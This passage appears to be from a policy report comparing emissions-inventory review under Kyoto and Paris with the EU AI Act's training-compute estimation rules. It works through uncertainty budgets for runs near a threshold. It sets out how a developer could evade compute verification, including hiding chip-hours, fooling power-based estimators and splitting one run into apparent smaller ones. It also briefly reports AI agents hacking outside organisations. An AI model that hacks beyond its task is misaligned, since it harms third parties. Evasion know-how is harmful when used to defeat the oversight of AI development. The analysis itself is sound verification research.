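The number of Parties is the least convincing explanation. Reviewing nearly 200 states instead of about 40 takes more people, and the concern about burden is in the text of the decision. But negotiators could have limited adjustments to the 20 or 30 largest emitters, just as they limited flexibility to developing countries. Calculating adjustments was also a small part of a Kyoto review. The number of Parties is probably a better explanation for why reviews became simpler and less frequent than for why reviewers lost the power to adjust.

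### The first reviews

By the end of 2025, review teams had completed 50 reviews with more than 300 experts, and the secretariat had scheduled over 30 more for the first half of 2026. These figures come from a UN announcement that EnviroNews Nigeria republished as *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026).

Reviews of developing countries' transparency reports started slowly. By 31 May 2025, 66 of these countries had submitted reports, but only one review had come out, according to UNFCCC (2025). Even if all the scheduled reviews took place, teams had reviewed only a little over 80 reports by mid-2026, while developing countries alone had submitted 91. Some states will therefore probably write their second report before they receive any comments on the first.

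Annex I Parties must still submit an inventory every year. In years without a transparency report, the secretariat's staff check these inventories for completeness and consistency in a simplified review that takes about 14 weeks. The lead reviewers praised the first round, in 2025, as efficient and timely. But this staff check is even further from the category-by-category examination that led to adjustments under Kyoto.

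Money is a constant difficulty for the reviews. In their 2025 conclusions, the lead reviewers mention "increasing financial constraints" and make several plans conditional on resources. They ask developed countries to give extra money and pay for their own experts, and all governments to release experts from their normal work for the whole review. The secretariat has not revised the main handbook for inventory reviewers for the new system, and UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) attributes this to a lack of resources. According to UNFCCC (2026), the organisation's core budget of 74.1 million euros for 2024 and 2025 was fully funded, but its fund for supplementary activities, which collects voluntary payments that partly support the reviews, had received only 130.2 million of a planned 215.6 million.

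Qualified people are apparently less scarce than they were. C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework* reports that governments added many new experts to the roster and that about 5,000 people passed the examinations in 2023 and 2024. But experts still need several free weeks to take part in a review, which is why the lead reviewers asked governments to release them.

Inconsistency between review teams, an old problem, has also returned. In May 2026, 87 experts met in Bonn and agreed on guidance for eight issues on which practice had varied or was unclear. UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) mentions missing tables, the use of flexibility, and targets that depend on outside help. Most of the attention went to progress towards targets, because states define their targets in many different ways, whereas Kyoto reviewers compared every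 state with the same kind of limit.

UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) summarises states' own views, based on ten submissions and the 91 developing-country reports. Many developing countries depend on a few trained officials and on foreign consultants, so they lose much of their knowledge when someone leaves. Many have large gaps in their data on farming, forests, energy and waste, and many received little help in preparing for the review itself. Applications to the Global Environment Facility, the fund that pays for much of this work, take so long that some states cannot plan their next report. But many states wrote that preparing the report had improved cooperation between ministries, and one plans to use its review to rely less on flexibility.

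These accounts are biased, because a state that wants more funding has a reason to stress its difficulties. They are still believable, since Slovakia, a richer country with years of practice, had similar trouble with a small staff and outside contractors.

### The United States leaves

The United States submitted its first transparency report under the Paris Agreement in December 2024. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the agreement in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States, which emits roughly a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases, therefore does not have to submit a second report.

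The duty to submit a yearly inventory comes from the 1992 climate convention, so leaving the Paris Agreement did not end it. But the United States missed the April 2025 deadline for that inventory, and in January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention too. Neither the reviewers nor the Article 15 committee could do anything about the missing inventory, because the reviewers had nothing to review and the committee deals only with the Paris Agreement.

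The effect on the reviews' finances is harder to establish. The United States normally paid about a fifth of the core budget, and Bloomberg Philanthropies, a foundation, promised to cover that share. At the end of 2025 the core budget was fully funded but the supplementary fund was short, and the published totals do not show how much of the shortfall is due to missing US contributions.

The US withdrawal shows that mild reviews do not guarantee participation. But it is poor evidence about whether adjustments deter participation, because Trump objected to the cost and fairness of the agreement as a whole, and no reviewer had imposed an emissions estimate on the United States. Canada likewise left Kyoto because of the cost of meeting its target.

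### Was the trade worth it?

The argument for review without adjustments is that more countries take part. According to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*, 109 countries, which together produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, had submitted their first reports by late 2025. Kyoto's limits, and therefore its adjustments, never applied to China, India or any other developing country.

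A recent inventory from a large country can improve knowledge of world emissions much more than an adjustment can. If a country's last inventory is ten years old and its emissions have grown by 3 per cent a year, the old figure understates current emissions by about 26 per cent. By comparison, Slovakia's disputed adjustments came to only 0.8 per cent.

Milder reviews may also make states more candid. A state that admitted a gap in its data risked losing allowances under Kyoto, but under Paris it risks a recommendation, and the admission may help it get funding.

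However, some of this participation would have happened anyway. Developing countries already reported under the convention, if less often and in less detail, and by May 2025 at least 157 of them had submitted a report of some kind. The argument also depends on whether states would have refused to join if reviewers had kept the power to adjust. It seems likely that they would have refused binding adjustments with financial consequences, given what governments had rejected in the negotiations. It is much less clear that they would have refused an adjustment without legal effect, such as a reviewers' estimate published beside the state's own.

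The argument against review without adjustments is that it leaves known errors uncorrected. If a review team under the Paris Agreement had doubted Slovakia's "not occurring" entries for fluorinated gases, it could only have recommended that Slovakia recheck them, and the inventory could have continued to show zero for years.

Such errors can decide whether a state appears to have met its target. If a state has a target of 400 million tonnes and reports 398 million, but has left out a source of 5 million, its reported total is below the target. The published review report may mention the missing source, so a careful reader can work out that the state probably missed its target, but most people will see only the headline figure.

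Recalculation causes a further difficulty when the target is a cut from projected emissions. Suppose a state projects emissions of 500 million tonnes for 2030, promises to keep them 20 per cent lower, at 400 million, and later reports 395 million. A better method then raises all of its figures by 10 per cent, which brings its revised emissions to 434.5 million. The state has missed its target if the projection stays at 500 million, but has met it if the projection also rises to 550 million, because the target is then 440 million. The lead reviewers discussed this problem in September 2025, could not agree, and postponed it to their next meeting. Kyoto avoided it by fixing each state's assigned amount in tonnes before trading began.

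The trade was probably worth it for the climate, because the largest gaps in the data were in countries that Kyoto's limits did not cover, and adjustments had rarely changed a total by much. This judgement depends on the targets being unenforceable. An uncorrected error does much more harm when a limit is binding and a state is close to it.

### Numerical checks on traded units

Carbon trading brings some arithmetic back. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, a state that has cut its emissions can sell part of the reduction to another state, which counts it towards its own target. To prevent both from counting the same tonnes, each makes a "corresponding adjustment". Despite the name, this is a bookkeeping entry that the states make themselves, and it has nothing to do with Kyoto's adjustments:

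emissions balance = reported emissions + units sold − units bought and used

Suppose one state emits 100 million tonnes and sells 5 million tonnes of emission reductions to another that emits 80 million. Their balances are 105 and 75 million, which add up to the 180 million tonnes they actually emitted. If the seller fails to add the 5 million to its balance, the total is only 175 million.

The secretariat can find this kind of mistake by comparing the two states' records. According to C2ES, negotiators agreed on the final reporting format in 2024, and a central platform will use it to produce the figures for each state's transparency report automatically. A separate team of experts reviews the information on each trading arrangement and can recommend how to correct inconsistent numbers. It sends its report to the Article 13 review team, which must include an expert on Article 6 where relevant.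 Neither the secretariat nor either team can change a state's entry.

The checks also cover transfers much better than they cover emissions. If the seller's true emissions were 103 million tonnes instead of 100, the records of the sale would still match. Reviewers may not ask whether the seller had 5 million tonnes to spare only because it set itself an easy target, a familiar problem with surplus allowances under Kyoto.

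Conservative estimates have returned only in the UN-supervised carbon market created by Article 6, where projects earn credits for reducing emissions below a baseline. The methods for calculating these credits must be conservative and set the baseline below business as usual, and an independent auditor must verify the reductions before the UN issues any credits. A company selling credits for 50,000 tonnes therefore faces a stricter test of its figures than a government reporting emissions of 500 million tonnes.

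## The EU AI Act's rules for estimating training compute

Since 18 July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have set out how developers who sell AI models in the European Union should estimate training compute. They are probably the most detailed rules any government has issued for a compute declaration, but the annex on training compute is only about five pages long, while the IPCC's methods for emissions fill five volumes.

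The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission was still offering the 2025 text in August 2026.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must assess and reduce the model's risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes its method.

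### The two official formulas

Both formulas are the common ones in shorthand. The hardware-based formula uses N for the number of chips, L for the running time in seconds, H for the peak speed per chip and U for utilisation:

C = N × L × H × U

One example in the annex is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, labelled "Model H". Training it took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the formula gives 6.6 × 10²³ operations, which the annex rounds down to 6.5 × 10²³.

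The architecture-based formula is the rule of thumb for language models, with P for parameters and D for training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

"Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 7.5 × 10²² operations.

The annex uses only one formula for each model, and applying the other to Model H gives a strange result. With 1 billion parameters, Model H would need about 110 trillion tokens to reach 6.6 × 10²³ operations, three times the 36 trillion used for the next highest model in the annex. With 36 trillion tokens, the total would be 2.2 × 10²³ operations and the utilisation about 16 per cent. Either the assumed 50 per cent was much too high, or the chip-hours included work that the formula based on parameters and tokens does not cover.

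Utilisation and peak speed are also easy to get wrong in the hardware formula. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip is busy, but the formula uses the chip's actual speed as a share of its peak. A chip can be busy close to 100 per cent of the time while running at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its format. If a developer trains in 8-bit and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak but enters the 16-bit peak in the formula, the estimate will be about half what it should be. If the records do not show the format, the conservative choice is the peak speed for the smallest format the chip supports.

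The architecture formula works only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations if all the parameters are counted and 4.5 × 10²⁴ if only the active ones are, so using the wrong count would put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. For such models, the Commission's general method is to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

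The formula also omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text the model processes at once. Relative to 6 × P × D, they add roughly:

context length ÷ (12 × width)

Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For a width of 16,384, the addition is about 4 per cent with texts of 8,192 tokens and 67 per cent with texts of 131,072. The guidelines include a warning about this in a footnote, but it compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, which appears to be a mistake. Every modern language model would pass that test, since a context of a million tokens would require only about 83,000 parameters. Developers usually train on very long texts only for a short final phase, so the error is often small, but a developer close to the threshold would need to calculate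 it.

### What counts

The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission considered a complete list impossible because training methods change so quickly, but it gives examples:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating synthetic data that are not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that are public |
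| Training every model whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recomputed activations |

Synthetic data are training data that another AI model produces. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, called its parent. Activations are the intermediate results of a pass through the model. Developers often delete them to save memory and recalculate them later.

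Counting the compute used to generate discarded tokens can put a model over the threshold. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. To get one trillion of those tokens, the developer generated 5 trillion with a larger model of 300 billion parameters and discarded the rest. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 5 trillion took another 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would give a total of 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

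If the developer had published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 7.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason does not apply to a developer that generated the data itself, and the guidelines do not cover this case.

If the developer distilled the new model from a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count either. That training might have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model benefits from them. Counting them would make the calculation harder, especially where another company trained the larger model, but leaving them out means that a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from its declared compute.

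Excluding recomputed activations can also determine whether a model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a developer recalculates all activations, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so counters on the chips might show 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations when only 9 × 10²⁴ count. The exclusion makes sense because repeating a calculation to save memory does not improve the model. But it means that a hardware reading, which might look like the most objective evidence available, must be corrected using the developer's account of how it trained the model.

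Any training the same provider does after release also counts toward the model's total, so if a model took 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations before release and an update takes another 10²⁴, the provider has to notify the Commission.

### Accurate to within 30 per cent

Providers may use any method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. They are expected to document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainties.

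An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ operations can therefore represent a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the true total could be above the threshold and still be within the permitted error. The guidelines attach no probability to the 30 per cent margin, whereas the IPCC asks for a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the margin were also a 95 per cent confidence interval and the errors were normally distributed, an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ would mean about a 23 per cent chance that the true total was above the threshold.

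The annex contains no rule on which figure prevails in such a case. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the duty to notify before training depends on whether the "estimated value" meets the threshold, which suggests that the central estimate counts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute. But the Act's threshold applies to the compute actually used. If the Commission later established that training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider would have been subject to the extra duties from the moment it crossed the threshold. It could argue that its estimate was within the permitted margin, but the guidelines leave open whether that would protect it from a fine.

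Letting providers choose their method makes the problem worse. Suppose the hardware formula gives 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the architecture formula gives 9.2 × 10²⁴. These are well within 30 per cent of each other, so a provider could honestly believe that either is accurate enough and use the lower one. The guidelines do not require it to calculate both or to explain the difference. The IPCC's rules are stricter, because a state must use a higher-tier method for its key categories unless it can justify not doing so.

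The Commission allowed the wide margin partly because providers have to make some estimates before training is complete. That is a good reason for a wide margin on forecasts, but a weaker one after training, when the developer has its logs and can usually calculate the compute much more precisely. The guidelines do not narrow the margin at that point.

The Commission would not normally see an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because only providers at or above the threshold have to notify it. The provider would record the estimate in its technical documentation and hand it over on request. If the model is below the threshold and released under a free and open-source licence, the provider may not have to keep that documentation either. Models just below the threshold, whose status is most doubtful, are therefore subject to fewer notification and documentation requirements than models above it.

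### Comparing the two estimates

Comparing the two methods' estimates is one possible check on a declaration. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses this check, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, does not represent the Commission's position.

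Meta's Llama 3.1 is a convenient test because the company published many details of its training. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100 hours. At 37 per cent utilisation, the hardware formula gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, only 7 per cent more. At 43 per cent, it gives 4.7 × 10²⁵, about a quarter more. All three estimates are far above the 10²⁵ threshold, so the differences don't affect the model's legal status, but a similar gap could decide the status of a smaller model.

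Such a comparison is a weak check if the two estimates share inputs. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6 × P × D by the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. If a developer then puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result has to equal 6 × P × D, whether or not that figure is correct. A reviewer would need a utilisation figure from counters on the chips, corrected for recomputation.

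The developer also supplies every input, so it could hide part of a training run by leaving out chip-hours and tokens in the same proportion, and the two estimates would still match. Kyoto's reviewers had the same problem with fuel statistics, which often came from the government under review. Erben and colleagues suggest that third parties such as cloud companies could verify compute use without access to a developer's secrets. This would work best where the developer rents its chips, because a company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to check its figures.

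Outsiders without the developer's records can only make a rough estimate. If they know the chips and the training dates, but know only that utilisation was between 25 and 50 per cent, their highest estimate is twice their lowest. That is precise enough to challenge a declaration that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to decide whether a declared 9 × 10²⁴ should have been 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly updates a deployed model's parameters, with exceptions based on clear criteria. The Commission's guidelines are similar but also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data. The researchers acknowledge that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees, because most AI companies had not published how they trained their newest models. They add that their recommendations would probably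 have been different a year earlier.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical discussions with providers are the preferred first step, and these powers are kept in reserve.

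Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received one, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests to leading developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of enforcement.

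No dispute over a compute figure appears to have become public. This is unsurprising, because the companies with the most powerful models are well above the threshold and have nothing to gain from arguing over a 20 or 30 per cent difference in an estimate. Disputes are more likely with smaller developers, more of which will have models near the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments to the Act that took effect in July, mentions no change to the threshold.

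A higher threshold would exempt many smaller developers, but it would also shift the range in which estimates are in doubt. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that range would run from 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and the companies making those estimates would be larger and better able to keep precise records.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of its employees work on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. Reviewing some 40 inventories under the Kyoto Protocol took the equivalent of about 18 full-time employees a year. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the AI Office's staff also test models and investigate incidents, and checking compute estimates is only a small part of their job.

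Independent experts have a smaller role under the AI Act than they had under Kyoto. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office and national authorities. The panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risks, but the guidelines do not make it responsible for reviewing every notification. The Commission has also set up a secure tool for employees to report violations. An employee might well know about chip-hours missing from a declaration, and Kyoto's reviewers had no comparable source.

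### Who may substitute a number

The procedures differ most in what happens when the authority does not believe a figure:

| | Kyoto inventory | EU compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every state with an emissions limit, every year | Providers at or above the threshold |
| Method | IPCC methods, with higher tiers for key categories | Any method accurate to within 30% |
| Who checks | An international team of experts | The AI Office |
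| If documentation is missing | The team may calculate a conservative figure | The AI Office may demand information and the Commission may impose a fine |
| Who decides a dispute | The Compliance Committee | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |

The guidelines contain no procedure for replacing a provider's estimate and no default utilisation or conservativeness factor. If a provider does not notify a model that is above the threshold, the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk and fine the provider. To do so on the basis of compute, the Commission would have to show, with its own estimate, that training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider could challenge every assumption in that estimate, whereas under the Kyoto Protocol missing documentation was enough to justify an adjustment.

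The Commission can, however, designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its compute is below the threshold. A model with an estimated 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations could therefore come under the extra duties without anyone settling its true compute. The Kyoto Protocol had no such alternative, because its accounts required a number of tonnes.

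A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission must show the provider a draft before rejecting its arguments, much as Kyoto's review teams had to send a state their draft report. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider that expects to lose the argument at 1.4 × 10²⁵ may prefer a method that gives 1.1 × 10²⁵.

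The Commission would have longer to discover an error than Kyoto's reviewers, who could normally adjust only the latest year in an inventory. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help only if the provider still had the logs and other records from the training run.

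The lack of a substitute figure does little harm as long as exceeding 10²⁵ only leads to closer scrutiny. A provider whose estimate is wrongly below the threshold avoids some duties, but the Commission can still impose them by designating the model. If a law or treaty prohibited training runs above a certain size, the authority would have to decide how many operations a run had taken, because it could not designate the model on other grounds instead. The EU's guidelines provide no way to do this without the developer's cooperation.

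## An uncertainty budget for a training run near a limit

Suppose a treaty prohibited training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer declared a run of 9.5 × 10²⁴. The treaty, the run and its error figures are invented. The developer used 5,000 chips for 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the developer puts utilisation at 40 per cent:

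5,000 × 4.8 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 9.5 × 10²⁴

The declared compute is about 5 per cent below the limit. To check whether that margin is enough, reviewers could draw up an uncertainty budget, which lists every source of error in an estimate with its size and its share of the total uncertainty.

### Four inputs and their errors

The developer knows how many chips it reserved, but a few may have been idle. It knows when the run started and ended, but not the length of every interruption. The peak speed comes from a data sheet, but chips slow down when they get hot. The developer guesses utilisation from similar runs and is 95 per cent confident that it was between 34 and 46 per cent, a relative uncertainty of 15 per cent either side of the 40 per cent midpoint.

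| Input | Uncertainty, utilisation guessed | Share of sum of squares | Uncertainty, utilisation logged | Share of sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Running time | 3% | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Peak speed | 5% | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Utilisation | 15% | 86% | 5% | 40% |
| Combined | 16% | | 8% | |

The combined figures come from the IPCC's formula for products, the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. When utilisation is guessed, the true total could be anywhere from 8.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.10 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 26 per cent chance that the run exceeded the limit.

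Utilisation accounts for most of the uncertainty. If the developer knew the other three inputs perfectly, the combined uncertainty would fall only from 16 to 15 per cent. If counters on the chips had recorded utilisation to within 5 per cent throughout the run, the range would narrow to between 8.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the chance of a violation would fall to about 9 per cent.

Even then the upper end is above the limit. To bring it within the limit, the developer needs a combined uncertainty of 5.3 per cent or less. Better utilisation data alone would not be enough, because the other three errors combine to 6 per cent. If the developer also used records of the chips' clock speeds, it could reach 5.1 per cent, with peak speed known to within 2 per cent and utilisation to within 3 per cent.

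### Errors that the formula misses

The formula assumes that the four errors are independent, but whether they are depends on where the utilisation figure comes from. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and according to its log the run processed 3.3 million tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, the run performed 1.98 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 40 per cent of what 5,000 chips could do at peak speed. If the developer calculates utilisation this way and then multiplies it by the same number of chips and the same peak speed, errors in those two inputs cancel. Only the errors in the running time and the token log remain, and they combine to about 6 per cent.

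Shared errors can also make the uncertainty larger. If a state declares 20 runs of equal size and guesses utilisation separately for each, with an independent error of 15 per cent, utilisation contributes 3.4 per cent to the uncertainty of the state's total. If the state applies one guess to all 20, utilisation contributes the full 15 per cent. The same happens when a greenhouse gas inventory applies one default emission factor to every region's cattle.

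An error in the number format is too large for the peak-speed row to cover. The calculation uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴, which is the 16-bit peak. If the developer trained in 8-bit and measured its 40 per cent against the 8-bit peak, the true total would be 1.9 × 10²⁵. The total is therefore either about right or wrong by a factor of two, and a bell curve with a 5 per cent margin does not describe that risk. The training configuration would show which case applies, so reviewers should ask for it before they calculate any range.

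On a shared cluster, the number of chips is harder to establish. Suppose the 5,000 chips belong to a cluster of 8,000 that also serves customers and runs experiments. If the training run also used 400 of the other chips, the total rises to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the limit. The cluster's electricity bill would not show this, because it covers all 8,000 chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log that would help, in which AI companies record the chip-hours, chip type, time window and owner of every workload, along with the code and data for research jobs. Companies would separately estimate how much of their hardware was idle, including spares and racks not yet in service, and a third-party auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too easy to cheat but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent.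 They reached that figure by argument rather than testing, and it applies to how a company divides its compute between activities, not to the size of one run. Recording chip-hours would also not reduce the uncertainty in the utilisation term.

Restarts mostly cause bias. When a chip fails, the run stops, goes back to its last saved state and repeats the lost steps. If 60 failures each lose 30 minutes of work and cause 20 minutes of downtime, they take up about 3.7 per cent of the 56 days. A developer that applies the utilisation of an undisturbed hour to all 56 days therefore declares too much compute. Subtracting the downtime is uncontroversial, because the chips did nothing. The repeated steps are real operations, but a developer could compare them to failed experiments, which the EU's guidelines do not count.

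### Doubt about what counts

Better instruments cannot settle whether repeated steps count. For reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the same kind of doubt involves far more operations.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Suppose the declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ covers only the pre-training run. Afterwards the model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, which takes 10²⁴ operations. It then learns from one trillion of those tokens, which takes another 6 × 10²³. Before pre-training, a larger model with 400 billion parameters had generated 3 trillion tokens of unpublished synthetic data, at a cost of 2.4 × 10²⁴. The total depends on the rule:

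| What the rule counts | Total | Range at 16% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.10 × 10²⁵ |
| Also learning from the attempts | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| Also generating the attempts | 1.11 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.29 × 10²⁵ |
| Also generating the synthetic data | 1.35 × 10²⁵ | 1.13 × 10²⁵ to 1.57 × 10²⁵ |

The broadest rule gives a total 42 per cent above the narrowest. If all four measurement errors reached the top of their ranges at once, they would add only 27 per cent. The developer has probably complied under the narrowest rule but has almost certainly broken the limit under the broadest, even with its poor utilisation data.

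Reviewers should calculate a separate total and range for each reading of the rule, not add a row for "definition, 30 per cent" to the budget. That row would raise the combined uncertainty to 34 per cent, with a range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.27 × 10²⁵, and would present a choice for the treaty's members as if it were a property of the chips. Croatia's dispute over its base year was also about what to count rather than how to measure it.

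The EU's guidelines would probably count everything in the table, since they include fine-tuning and private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommend counting computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, but this rule is harder to apply to the attempts. They point out that newer methods, such as having a model learn by playing against itself, rely heavily on the kind of computation a finished model performs when it answers a question. In the example, generating the attempts takes more operations than learning from them.

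Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that it was probably less than 10 per cent of pre-training compute for one version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. But it had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could match pre-training compute within half a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because it focused on this later stage of training, using a smaller model.

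Leaving reinforcement learning out would also miss much of what makes a model capable. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. This is a good reason for a broad rule, although such a rule requires the developer to keep records of several stages of work, some of which may have taken place long before the declared run.

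### Estimating a run from its power use

Reviewers may not be allowed to see a developer's logs, or may not trust them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that instead uses power meters and other sensors in the data centre. Reviewers would estimate the total computation from the sensor readings and test whether the declared jobs add up to it. They would need to know what utilisation to expect from a given job on a given cluster, which the paper lists as an open research problem.

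In 2026 a researcher tried a small version of such a check on a machine with two linked Nvidia V100 chips, a model several generations old. The estimating software had access to the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them, but not to the code. The researcher ran small language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, ten times each. A separate program calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

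The basic idea was to subtract the energy that went into other things and divide the rest by the energy cost of one operation:

operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher fitted the constants on two-thirds of the configurations, tested the estimate on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1 per cent with all three signals and 12.9 per cent with power alone, so the other two signals had made the estimate worse. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4 per cent.

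These figures understate the uncertainty, because half of all errors are larger than the median. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 10.4 per cent corresponds to a 95 per cent range of about 30 per cent either way. For the declared run, that range is 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.24 × 10²⁵, nearly twice as wide as the range based on the developer's own guess at utilisation.

The researcher then tried to fool the system while using at most twice the normal chip time. Limiting the chips' power and pausing very briefly between training steps had no effect. Processing unusually large batches of text worked better, as did unusual settings for the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25 per cent. In the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low, which would make a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations look like one of 8.9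 × 10²⁴. The neural network was the most accurate method on honest runs but also the easiest to fool.

Another trick made the software misidentify where a job began and ended, without changing the estimate. Three six-second pauses made it record one run as four. A run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations would then appear as four runs of about 2.4 × 10²⁴, each far below the limit. Reviewers could counter this by adding up all the operations the chips performed, but on a shared cluster they would then have to separate the training run from the other work.

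The experiment is weak evidence about real data centres, which have thousands of newer chips. One person played both the inspector and the cheat, and so knew the estimator's weaknesses better than a real cheat might. But the test did not allow tampering with the power readings, which came from the chips' own sensors, and a government hiding a run might well try that. It is also unclear whether a model trained with the odd settings would be any good. The results suggest that power readings could expose a run several times over the limit, but they could not settle a dispute over 5 per cent.

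### Public estimates of Claude's compute

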